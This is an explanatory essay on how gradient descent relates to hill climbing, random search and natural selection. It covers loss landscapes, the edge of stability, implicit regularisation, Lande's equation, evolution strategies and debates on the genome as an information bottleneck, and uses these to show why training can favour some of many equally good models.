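# Gradient descent as hill climbing, how it differs from random search, and what that means for predicting AI behaviour

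## What are hill climbing, gradient descent and random search?

Gradient descent is the procedure developers use to train modern AI models. A model contains an enormous set of adjustable numbers, and gradient descent changes them all together, a little at a time, in the direction that most quickly improves the model's score on example data. Many writers class it as a form of hill climbing, a search that makes small changes to a current candidate and keeps those that improve its score. Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, counts natural selection as a hill climber too. Random search picks candidates by chance, without using the slope of the score. Hill climbing and random search overlap, since a search can make small changes at random and keep those that improve the score.

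People who try to predict how AI models will behave disagree about which of these pictures fits training. The disagreement matters because training data leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. They therefore consider standard testing insufficient to assure the safety of widely deployed general systems.

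Suppose the training data consist of two examples, in which input 0 goes with output 0 and input 1 goes with output 1. The rules "return the input" and "return the square of the input" both fit these examples perfectly, but for the input 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 100. Any score based only on the two examples will be the same for both rules, so if a search returns one rather than the other, something besides the score must have determined which.

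### Weights, loss and landscape

A neural network is a mathematical function with blanks in it. Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* starts with the equation of a straight line, y = a × x + b, which becomes a particular function once a and b are chosen. A network is a larger template whose blanks are called weights, or parameters, and together they determine the network's output for every possible input. Cotra's miniature network takes in three numbers, outputs two, and has ten weights. Six of them combine the inputs into two weighted sums, a simple rule replaces any negative sum with zero, and the other four repeat the process on the results. When she wrote in 2021, the largest networks in regular use had hundreds of billions of weights.

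The loss measures how badly the model does on its training data, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. For a model that assigns probabilities to answers, a common choice of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. If that probability rises from 10% to 11%, the loss on the example falls from about 2.30 to 2.21. This happens even if the model still favours a wrong answer, in which case the number of correct answers would not change.

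The loss landscape is a map in which each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting. With two weights it looks like ordinary terrain, with ridges and valleys, but a real model has as many directions to move in as it has weights. Training moves the weights towards low ground. Hill climbing is the same process with the landscape turned upside down, so that it moves towards high ground.

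Height on this map depends only on the training data, so it doesn't show how a model generalises, meaning how it behaves on inputs it was not trained on. "Return the input" and "return the square" both have a loss of zero, but they give different outputs for most other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour some of the models that fit the data over others. It can come from the network's design, the starting weights or the search procedure.

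### Three procedures

Pure random search is guess and check. It draws a complete setting of the weights at random, measures the loss, and stops if the loss is low enough. Otherwise it discards the setting and draws again, using no information from the failed draw. If a share p of all settings would succeed, the search needs 1/p draws on average, so when one setting in a million succeeds, it needs an average of a million draws. This follows because the search always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it began. The expected number of draws E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = 1/p.

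In the Stanford lecture *Regularization and Optimization*, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) call random search a "very bad idea". In their image-labelling example, it reaches 15.5% accuracy, against about 99.7% for the best systems. Some of that gap comes from differences between the models, because the lecture uses a simple linear classifier and the best systems are far more complex.

Hill climbing by random change also starts with a random setting, but then keeps working from it. Each step makes a small random change and measures the loss again, keeping the change if the loss has fallen and undoing it if not. Some versions also keep changes that leave the loss exactly the same, a difference that matters a good deal below. Others test a batch of random changes at each step and keep the best.

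Gradient descent replaces the trial changes with a calculation. For each weight, it works out how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed put. The list of these slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the procedure steps the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Fei-Fei and colleagues give an example in which a model has a loss of 1.25347 and its first weight is 0.34. Raising that weight by 0.0001 lowers the loss to 1.25322, so the slope, which is the change in loss divided by the change in the weight, is −2.5. The same test gives a slope of 0.6 for the second weight, which is −1.11, and 0 for the third. With a step size of 0.01, the update would raise the first weight to 0.365, lower the second to −1.116, and leave the third unchanged.

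Testing weights one by one like this is slow, since every weight needs its own measurement of the loss. Calculus gives the whole gradient exactly and quickly, which makes the method practical for large models. Cotra compares this to trying every possible direction at once. The comparison holds for small steps, because the gradient determines the slope in every direction. Unlike the hill climber, gradient descent takes each step without first checking that it lowers the loss.

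When a model has many weights, a random step is much less effective than a gradient step. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction is typically only about 1/√n as steep as the steepest one. With a million weights, a random step that happens to go downhill therefore lowers the loss by roughly a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same small length. A textbook chapter, *Random search*, warns that random local search "scales terribly" with dimension and rules it out for many deep-learning applications.

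In practice, developers rarely compute the gradient over all the training data, because that would take too much computation at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead makes a noisy estimate of the gradient from a small random batch, commonly 32, 64 or 128 examples according to the lecture. Adam, one popular refinement of SGD, averages recent gradients and gives each weight its own effective step size. Developers call any such update rule an optimiser.

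### A hundred switches

Suppose a panel has 100 on-off switches, each with one correct position, and the score is the number of correct switches. Guess and check has to get all 100 right in the same draw. Only one of the 2^100 possible settings qualifies, so the search takes about 1.3 × 10^30 draws on average, or some 40 trillion years at a billion draws a second.

Now let a climber flip one randomly chosen switch at a time and keep the flip if the score improves. Start it with 50 switches right. The chance that the next flip lands on one of the 50 wrong switches is 50/100, so the first improvement takes two tries on average. With 49 wrong switches left, the wait is 100/49 tries, and so on down to the last wrong switch, which takes 100 tries by itself. The total is

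100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/50) ≈ 450 tries.

Each wait follows the 1/p rule, and the sum of the waits also appears in the coupon collector problem, which asks how many random coupons a collector must draw to own one of every kind. In *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, Doerr and Doerr (2013) proved that a climber starting from a random setting needs only about half a try less on average than one starting with exactly half the switches right. Their result holds for any score that always rises when a switch moves to its correct position, even if some switches are worth more points than others. A bound in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) implies that even if every switch starts wrong, fewer than one run in a hundred would need more than about 960 tries.

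The climber's advantage depends on partial credit. If the panel gives a point only when all 100 switches are right, the puzzle becomes what researchers call a needle-in-a-haystack problem. A climber that accepts only strict improvements then rejects every flip and never leaves its starting point, unless it started within one flip of the answer. A climber that also accepts ties does move, but at random. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) analyses a version that flips each switch independently with probability c/n, where n is the number of switches. It needs about 2^n / (1 − e^−c) tries. At the usual setting, c = 1, that is roughly 1.6 × 2^n, which is worse than guessing, because the climber flips no switches in about 37% of its tries. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) explains that even a cleverer search cannot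 beat exhaustive search if it gets no useful feedback until it hits the answer.

An intermediate case divides the switches into blocks and gives a point for each completed block. Doerr and Kelley cite a result that a climber on this score takes time proportional to 2^d × (n/d) × log(n/d + 1), where n is the number of switches and d is the number in each block. For ten blocks of ten, that is on the order of tens of thousands of tries, ignoring a constant factor. The time now grows exponentially with the size of a block, the largest piece the search must get right without guidance, rather than with the size of the whole panel.

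Gradient descent needs a slope, so it can't work on switches, but it can work on dials that turn smoothly. Suppose each switch is replaced with a dial, and the loss is the sum of the squared distances between the dials and their correct positions. With a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks every dial's error to 80% of its previous size. After 20 updates, the errors are about 1% of their original size, and a million dials would take the same number of updates. With the all-or-nothing score, the loss would be flat around the dials' current positions, so the gradient would be zero and the dials wouldn't move.

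### Speed and selection

The panel has one correct setting, so every successful search finds the same answer, and searches differ only in how long they take. But in a neural network, many settings of the weights fit the training data. We can add this to the puzzle by making the score depend only on the first 50 switches and having the other 50 control what the machine does in situations that never come up in training. Now 2^50 settings, about a million billion, get a perfect score.

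Guess and check finds a model with all 50 scored switches set correctly after about 2^50 draws, and every arrangement of the 50 unscored switches is equally likely. Suppose a climber instead starts with all 100 switches off, when the 50 scored ones should be on, and keeps a flip only if it improves the score. It finishes in about 450 tries. Flipping an unscored switch never improves the score, so the climber always returns the same model, with all the unscored switches off. Its success rate on the scored task would not reveal this preference.

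If the same climber starts from a random setting, however, the preference disappears. The unscored switches keep their random starting positions, so every arrangement of them is equally likely. This matches the result of guess and check, although the climber is still trillions of times faster.

How fast a search succeeds is therefore a separate question from which of the many successful models it returns, though discussions of AI training often confuse the two. The speed of gradient descent is not by itself evidence that it favours different models from those guessing would find. Even if the two methods favoured similar models, guessing would still be an impractical way to train them. Speed limits which models people can build in practice. Predictions of what a finished model will do on new inputs depend instead on which successful model the search returns, as do attempts to infer an AI's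 goals by counting the models that would pass training.

In real networks, as in puzzles, the search procedure can affect which solution is found. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that their field has focused too much on how fast optimisers are, a habit borrowed from simpler problems. On a bowl-shaped landscape, optimisers that reach the bottom differ only in how soon they get there. A neural network's landscape has many low places, and different optimisers can end up in different ones. They therefore distinguish the functions a network could represent under some setting of its weights from the smaller set that training can reach.

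Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another, using three optimisers: SGD, the Adam variant AdamW, and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight alters the slope for another. In each of ten runs, all three optimisers started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal representations of the images occupied fewer dimensions. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method.

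*Identity Crisis* (2019) comes closer to the case of two rules that both fit the training data. It compared several popular optimisers and found that they reached different global minima, where the training loss is as low as possible, and that the resulting networks behaved drastically differently on test examples. Some of the optimisers needed smaller step sizes to keep training stable, which could have affected the comparison, so the paper also tested plain SGD at those step sizes. But every method in both experiments follows the slope, so the results can't show how far the solutions these methods find differ from those found by guess and check.

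## Does gradient descent really move steadily downhill?

Gradient descent moves steadily downhill only when its steps are small enough, and training with steps that small can be very slow. With the step sizes developers use, the loss rises on many steps but falls over hundreds or thousands of them. Many different models can fit the training data well, and step size influences which one training produces, so it can affect generalisation as well as speed.

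### Small steps and large steps

Close to the current weights, the loss is almost a plain slope. If the weights change by a small amount d, the loss changes by about g · d, where g is the gradient and the dot means multiplying each weight's change by its slope and adding up the results. Gradient descent sets d = −η × g, where η (eta) is the step size, so the loss changes by about

−η × ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. A sum of squares is never negative, so the predicted change is a fall unless every slope is zero. In the lecture example above, the slopes were −2.5, 0.6 and 0 and the step size was 0.01, which gives a predicted fall of 0.01 × (6.25 + 0.36), or about 0.066.

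This prediction assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the step, but it changes as the weights move. Curvature is the rate of that change, and including it gives a better estimate:

change in loss ≈ −η × ‖g‖² × (1 − ηλ/2)

Here λ (lambda) is the curvature in the direction of the step. If λ is positive, the estimated loss falls only if η is below 2/λ. A larger step carries the weights so far past the low point that they end up higher on the other side than they started.

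With a single weight x and a loss of ½ax², the estimate is exact. The curvature is a, and each update multiplies x by 1 − ηa, where η is the step size. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20, which puts the threshold at a step size of 0.1. At a step size of 0.09, each update multiplies x by −0.8, so x changes sign every time while the loss shrinks. At 0.11, each update multiplies x by −1.2. Starting from x = 1, the loss climbs from 10 to 14.4 to 20.7 and keeps growing.

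Their example also has a second direction, with a curvature of only 1. A step size of 0.11 shrinks the error in that direction by 11% per step, even as the error in the other direction grows. The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole model, and a step small enough for that direction makes slow progress in flatter ones. The dials in the last section avoided this conflict because their loss had the same curvature in every direction.

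### What goes into a real training step

The gradient that SGD estimates from a batch can point the wrong way. Suppose four training examples give slopes of 3, 1, −1 and −7 for one weight. The average is −1, so a step based on all four would raise the weight. A batch of only the first two has an average slope of 2, so a step based on it would lower the weight. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) write each SGD update as a full-data step plus a noise term for this error. The errors average out over random batches, but a single step can raise the loss on the full data.

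Most language models also train with AdamW, the Adam variant mentioned earlier. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, give a general update that covers AdamW and plain SGD. In simplified form, it is:

average = β × old average + (1 − β) × batch gradient

new weights = old weights − η × (average ÷ scale) − η × decay × old weights

The running average is called momentum. With β = 0.9, the value used in their language-model runs, the newest gradient makes up only a tenth of the average, so the weights can keep moving in an old direction for a while after the slope has reversed. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero whether or not that lowers the loss on the data.

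Adam divides each weight's step by roughly the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose one weight has a steady slope of 10 and another a steady slope of 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, but Adam moves both by about the same amount. Adam's step still goes downhill, but at an angle of about 44 degrees to the direction of steepest descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, also changes the step's direction, by giving roughly equal strength to all the independent directions in the gradient of a weight matrix.

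### The edge of stability

The loss sometimes rises during training, and batch noise and momentum are two possible causes. Cohen and colleagues removed both by training networks with plain gradient descent on the full training set. They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, during training.

In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With a step size of 0.01, the stability threshold was 2/0.01 = 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time. After about 215 steps, the loss spiked. It then started to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold. In the simple valley above, the swings would have kept growing.

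The researchers named this regime the edge of stability. They found it in many kinds of network, including a Transformer, the design behind most language models. The sharpness rose less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. When they cut the step size partway through one run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new threshold.

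Training can stay below the threshold, but it may take far longer. For one image network, the researchers approximated the path that training would follow with infinitely small steps, and the sharpness along it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a step size small enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, while training with a step size of 0.16 took 329. The researchers also tried shrinking the step size as the sharpness rose, so that the loss would fall at every step. This did much worse than keeping the step size fixed, even though the fixed step size often raised the loss.

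A later paper, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), explains why the swings don't grow until training fails. It builds on earlier work showing that the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. To see how, suppose the loss in a valley of varying width is ½S(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and S(y) is the curvature of the walls. The slope along the valley is then ½x² × S′(y), where S′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes with y. When x swings from one side to the other, the sideways pushes cancel out. But x² is positive on both sides, so every swing also pushes the weights towards the wider part of the valley, where the curvature is lower and the swings die down.

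Averaged over the swings, the gradient that training follows is approximately

gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. This is the formula for one unstable direction, and the paper extends it to several. The resulting smooth path is the central flow. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along it, so the steady descent of the hill-climbing picture does exist, but in the averaged path. The loss at the actual weights is higher because the weights are usually partway up the valley walls. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, but the central flow closely tracked real training runs on a range of networks. It was less accurate at very large step sizes.

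The step size therefore sets the speed of training and can also change its route, because it confines the averaged path to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

### Large language models

The threshold is harder to define for language models, which train on batches with adaptive optimisers. Cohen and colleagues had already found in 2021 that the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value under SGD. Some updates still raised the expected training loss and others lowered it, whereas smaller steps would have lowered it consistently.

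Measuring sharpness directly also takes a lot of computation for a large model. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, instead look for the smallest step along the current update direction that would raise the loss. This usually takes five or six loss evaluations. Using saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of openly released language models, they found that curvature kept rising during training in models of up to 7 billion weights. They also worked out the threshold for Adam, which applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling. With β = 0.9, this threshold is about 19 times the plain value of 2/η.

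Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, using models with 43 million to 787 million weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for directions that curve downwards, and simulated training at several step sizes. In one example, the simulation was stable at the step size in use but became unstable at one 20% larger. Many checkpoints were this close to instability, but those from runs with small batches were not. Training also moved away from instability when developers cut the step size sharply, as they commonly do near the end.

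Raising the step size partway through training can also make the loss rise at first but end up lower than it would have been without the change. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, where they trained models of 22 million and 130 million weights using a version of Muon without momentum. But Cai and colleagues found that step sizes far above the best range gave a worse final loss.

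Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, offer an explanation for a similar pattern. In the training schedule they studied, the step size stays high for most of the run and then drops quickly. The loss stays fairly high until the step size drops, then falls sharply, and often finishes lower than it would under a more gradual schedule. They suggest that the landscape resembles a river valley. Large steps bounce the weights between steep hillsides while carrying them quickly downstream, and smaller steps at the end let them settle near the river. The explanation fits the loss curves, but the shape of the landscape is a conjecture.

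### A preference among equally good models

Finite steps can also influence which low point the search reaches. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with the smooth path that infinitely small steps would follow. Over the span of one step, the smooth path moves the weights by about −ηg + ½η²Hg, where Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction. An actual step moves them by −ηg, because it ignores the turn in the path. The difference is −½η²Hg, and since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², the actual step is close to a smooth descent on a slightly different loss:

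modified loss = loss + (η/4) × ‖gradient‖²

Larger steps therefore act like a stronger penalty on steep ground. Nobody adds this penalty to the code, and the update rule is unchanged. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, explains that the penalty appears only when gradient descent is compared with the smooth path.

Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. If the only training example has input 1 and output 1, every pair with a × b = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The penalty relative to the loss grows with a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. In their experiments, larger steps led to solutions with smaller values of a² + b². The stability threshold also favours these solutions, because a² + b² is the sharpness at each perfect fit. Training could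 settle at (1, 1) with step sizes up to 1, but at (10, 0.1) only with step sizes up to about 0.02.

All of these pairs compute the same function, so here the preference changes the weights but not the model's behaviour. In larger networks, it may change both. Barrett and Dherin found that larger step sizes went with higher test accuracy in image networks, and that adding the penalty explicitly also raised accuracy. But the formula holds only for moderate steps. In their central-flow paper, Cohen and colleagues found that the formula slightly improved predictions below the stability threshold and failed at the edge of stability. It is also unclear how much a preference for flat ground helps in general. Kalra and colleagues note that flatter solutions generalise better in some settings and worse in others.

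A similar analysis of SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) finds a penalty on the size of each batch's gradient, so the weights tend towards places where every batch has a small gradient. Many researchers have credited batch noise with much of the success of neural networks. Geiping and colleagues tested whether training needs this noise, using an image network on CIFAR-10.

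The SGD baseline reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images. Using the full dataset at every step, with the other settings unchanged, cut this to 75.42%. Training for longer raised it to 87.36%, and limiting the length of each step raised it to 93.85%. Adding the batch-gradient penalty explicitly, along with a larger step size, brought it to 95.68%. These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. A version with no randomness during training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set of images.

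Batch noise was therefore unnecessary in this setting, and adding random noise to the full-batch gradient did not close the gap. This is evidence against a special role for randomness. But because the best full-batch runs included a penalty designed to copy one effect of small batches, the experiment does not settle whether training needs the preference that the randomness creates.

### Why small valleys rarely trap the search

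A hill climber can get stuck on a small hill, where every direction leads down even though a higher peak stands nearby. Gradient descent can get stuck in the same way at a local minimum, a low point surrounded by higher ground. The penalty on steep ground doesn't help it escape, since every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the modified one, as Barrett and Dherin showed.

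With many weights, though, a point can be flat without being a trap. At an ordinary local minimum the loss curves upwards in every direction, so a single downward direction is enough for gradient descent to escape. Suppose each direction at a flat point were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. With two weights, the chance of a local minimum would be one in four. With 100 weights, it would be about one in 10^30, the same as the chance of guessing the whole panel of 100 switches. The curvatures in a real network are not independent, so this only illustrates why the two-dimensional picture misleads.

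A saddle point is a flat point where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others, and it can delay the search. If the downward curvature is 0.1 and the step size is also 0.1, the distance from the saddle grows by just 1% per step, so moving from a distance of 0.001 to a distance of 1 takes about 700 steps. If the search starts exactly level with the saddle in the downward direction, the slope in that direction is zero, so a little noise helps it move away. Geiping and colleagues review proofs that plain gradient descent can also avoid saddle points, though saddle points slow it much more than a randomly perturbed version. According to the same review, bad local minima exist and specialised search methods can find them, but gradient descent from standard starting weights does not.

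Language-model training fits this picture. Cai and colleagues found that the loss curved downward in some directions throughout pretraining, so the weights were not in a region where it curved upward in every direction. After the opening phase, the strongest downward curvature was at most about a tenth as large as the strongest upward curvature.

Good solutions can also form connected regions. In the two-weight model, the perfect fits form a continuous curve, and a network with many spare weights can have a connected region of low loss with far more dimensions. In the closest evidence from language models, Wen and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between pretraining checkpoints. During the phase with large steps, the loss dipped between two checkpoints, so no ridge separated them. This shows only that nearby points on one training route can be connected, because the study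 didn't compare independent solutions.

Gradient descent is still a local search that builds on its earlier steps and follows the slope. But unlike the climber on the switch panel, it often takes steps that temporarily raise the loss, and its step size and batches can make it more likely to reach some low-loss weights than others.

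## Is natural selection the same kind of process as gradient descent?

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve an existing design through small changes. Under strong simplifying assumptions, selection on average moves a population up the local slope of fitness, much as gradient descent moves a network down the local slope of the loss. Real evolution breaks most of those assumptions. Evolution also changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network that produces the behaviour.

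### Lande's equation

In 1979, the geneticist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes the average traits of a population in one generation:

change in average traits = G × gradient of log mean fitness

Mean fitness is the average number of surviving offspring per individual. The gradient gives, for each trait, how fast the logarithm of mean fitness would change if that trait's average rose slightly and the other averages stayed the same. G is a table of genetic variances, which measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and covariances, which measure how much pairs of traits vary together.

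Suppose leg length in some animal has a genetic variance of 4 cm² and a genetic covariance with neck length of 2 cm². If each extra centimetre of leg raises log fitness by 0.1 and neck length has no effect on fitness, average leg length increases by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 cm in a generation. Average neck length increases by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 cm, because some of the genes that lengthen legs also lengthen necks.

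Gradient descent has the same form as Lande's equation, with the step size in place of G. It uses the same step size for every weight and has no covariances. Adam is a little closer to Lande's version because it gives each weight its own step size. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) treats natural selection and learning algorithms as cases of one general equation. Lande's equation never predicts a downhill move, but the move it predicts is usually not the steepest. If a population has no heritable variation in some direction, it can't evolve in that direction, however steep the slope.

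The equation assumes that heritable trait values follow a bell curve, which is roughly true when many genes each have a small effect. It also assumes that the population is large enough for luck to average out, and that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on the makeup of the rest of the population. This last assumption often fails. For example, having sons leads to more grandchildren when males are rare, so the slope changes as the population changes, and the population can settle at a mixture instead of climbing to a peak. Predictions over many generations also require G to stay roughly constant.

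### Measuring a slope with random changes

Engineers can use a similar process to train a network without calculating its gradient. In evolution strategies, they make many copies of the network, add random changes to the weights of each copy, and score the results. They then estimate the gradient of the score as

(1 / (n × σ)) × the sum over all copies of (score × random change)

where n is the number of copies, σ (sigma) is the typical size of a change to one weight, and each random change is in units of σ. The weights then move in the direction of this estimate, towards the better copies.

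For a single weight x = 3 and a score of −x², the true slope is −6. With σ = 0.1, a copy at 3.1 has a change of +1 (in units of σ) and scores −9.61, while a copy at 2.9 has a change of −1 and scores −8.41. The estimate is (−9.61 + 8.41) / (2 × 0.1) = −6, so the search lowers the weight.

Strictly, the formula estimates the slope of the average score across all the copies. Lande's equation also uses an average, taken over the population. Both rely on the fact that when a variable follows a bell curve, its covariance with the score, divided by its variance, equals the slope of the average score.

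The estimate gets worse as the number of weights grows. With a million weights and a constant slope, 10,000 pairs of opposite changes to the weights give a direction about a tenth as steep as the true gradient. The approach can still work on sizeable networks. Uber released five papers supporting the view that evolutionary methods can train deep networks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

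### Mutation and selection in a neural network

Evolution strategies average over the copies, but natural selection keeps or discards whole organisms. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a search that is closer to natural selection. It adds a small random number to every weight of one network, keeps the new weights if the loss has not risen, and otherwise restores the old ones. This is the hill climber from the switch panel, applied to continuous weights.

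They showed that as the mutations become very small, the average change per try approaches

−(σ / √(2π)) × gradient / length of the gradient

where σ is again the typical size of the change to one weight. Very close up, the loss is a plain slope, so half of all mutations lead uphill and the search rejects them. The other half lead downhill by varying amounts, and their sideways parts cancel out on average. This leaves an average movement of about 0.4σ straight down the slope. Its length does not depend on the steepness of the slope, so the researchers compare it to clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of each step.

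They also analysed a search that sometimes accepts harmful mutations, with probability e^(−k × rise in loss), where k sets how strict the search is. On average, this search moves by −(kσ²/2) × gradient, the same as an ordinary gradient descent step with a step size of kσ²/2.

A single run can look very different from the average. In a network with 7,489 weights, the larger of two used to test the strict search, a typical accepted mutation is about 87σ long but moves the network only about 0.8σ downhill, and the rest of the movement is sideways. Downhill movement adds up over many tries while sideways movement partly cancels, but on a steady slope it would still take about 23,500 tries for the downhill distance to match the sideways distance.

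In the smaller test, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. In the network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs almost exactly matched the result of gradient descent. When the search also accepted harmful mutations, single runs looked little like gradient descent, though their average still followed it. Larger mutations could still train the network, but by a different path, and very large ones made learning impractically slow.

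Whitelam and colleagues infer that networks trained by the two methods should also generalise alike, because their weights would be the same. This is reasonable for the average of many runs with tiny mutations. But in practice a network would normally come from a single run, and the experiments compared weights and training loss on simple curves, not behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analysed a search that mutates one parent several times per generation and keeps the best of the parent and its mutants. With small mutations, this search again follows clipped gradient descent, with noise that differs by direction. Adding mutants brings diminishing returns. On a plain slope, the best of 100 mutants is on average about 2.5σ downhill, roughly six times as far as the search moves with one mutant, but finding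 it takes 100 times as many tests. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, report that evolutionary algorithms based on a model of biological mutation are also equivalent to SGD in certain settings.

### How far the match extends to real evolution

The match extends to natural selection only under many conditions. The genome must be a fixed list of continuous numbers, and mutations must be tiny and equally likely in every direction. Fitness must depend only on the genome, in a way that never changes. Each parent must have two offspring, and only one can become the next parent, with the fitter one more likely to do so. Genes must not mix between lineages. The match also holds for a larger population that does mix its genes, as long as they eventually mix throughout the population, so that it never splits into separate species.

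No real population meets all of these conditions. DNA consists of discrete letters, and some mutations are more likely than others, which biases the direction of change. Fitness also depends on rivals, predators and mates that are themselves evolving. In this respect, evolution is more like training a game-playing program against copies of itself than like training a model on a fixed collection of text.

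Even where the conditions hold, the match may be too common to be informative. In the simplified model, mutations have no preferred direction, and the loss is linear close to any point. Only the gradient then distinguishes one direction from another, so any search that prefers better points will follow it on average. By this standard, almost every local search is equivalent to gradient descent, including optimisers that reach different solutions in practice.

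The match also leaves out features of training that affect which solution it finds. Suppose two weights have slopes that average zero over the training data but always rise and fall together from one example to the next. SGD then moves both weights up or both down at each step, while random mutations move them independently, so the two searches take different paths even though the average slope is the same. The match also requires tiny steps, but Cohen and colleagues found that the larger steps common in training keep the weights in regions of lower sharpness.

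Natural selection and SGD are both local and partly random, and both tend to move along the slope. A varying environment could also give natural selection correlated noise, much as batches do for SGD. These similarities support expecting both processes to improve whatever the score measures, a little at a time. They give much weaker grounds for using evolution to predict which of many equally good models SGD will return, because that can depend on details the comparison leaves out.

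### Genes build a learner

In an online conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named another difference between evolution's search and gradient descent, the size of an information bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, which comes to 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky supposed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest describes how the brain wires itself. That leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

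If each synapse stored only one bit, the brain would hold more than 1.6 million times as much information as those 7.5 megabytes. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and gradient descent can adjust every weight. Yudkowsky's percentages are rough guesses, but even the whole genome holds far less information than the brain's connections would.

Anything evolution builds into the brain therefore has to be compact, and it usually reuses what is already there. Yudkowsky's example is empathy. If an animal already predicts others by simulating them with its own brain, a little extra wiring can make it feel some of what it imagines them feeling, which helps it do favours and build goodwill. Gradient descent on a much larger network has no such bottleneck, and Yudkowsky does not expect it to produce anything like an evolved human.

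Alexander questioned whether the bottleneck matters once evolution has produced the genome. He suggested that the genome might just set the structure of a learning system, in which case engineers could give an AI the same structure and experiences. Yudkowsky replied that a human's experiences are not in the right format for gradient descent. Alexander then suggested that he had been confusing two levels, because in humans evolution and childhood learning happen at different times through different algorithms, while in AI one algorithm does both at once. Yudkowsky agreed that this would explain the confusion, but he doubted that this kind of training alone would lead to AI with general human-level abilities.

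The genome's small size can also support a different comparison. If the genome can't hold most of what an adult knows, then the adult learned most of it, and that learning may be a better match for training than evolution is. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the code for a learning system, learning within a lifetime to training, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained model. In this comparison, human engineers take evolution's role because they write the code.

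Byrnes expects engineers to keep that role. He thinks automated search is best for producing programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to design by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and work by fairly simple principles, so they suit human design.

According to Byrnes, evolution shapes behaviour indirectly. A gene can change how fast an animal learns or what it finds rewarding, but it has little control over the animal's response to one particular situation. Gradient descent can change a model's response to a particular situation directly, because an example the model gets wrong provides slopes for the weights that produced the mistake.

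This comparison depends on how much of the mind comes from learning. CuriousApe11 (2023) asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* why people so often compare the two processes, and Byrnes replied that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. But he noted that another school of thought, which he associates with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role.

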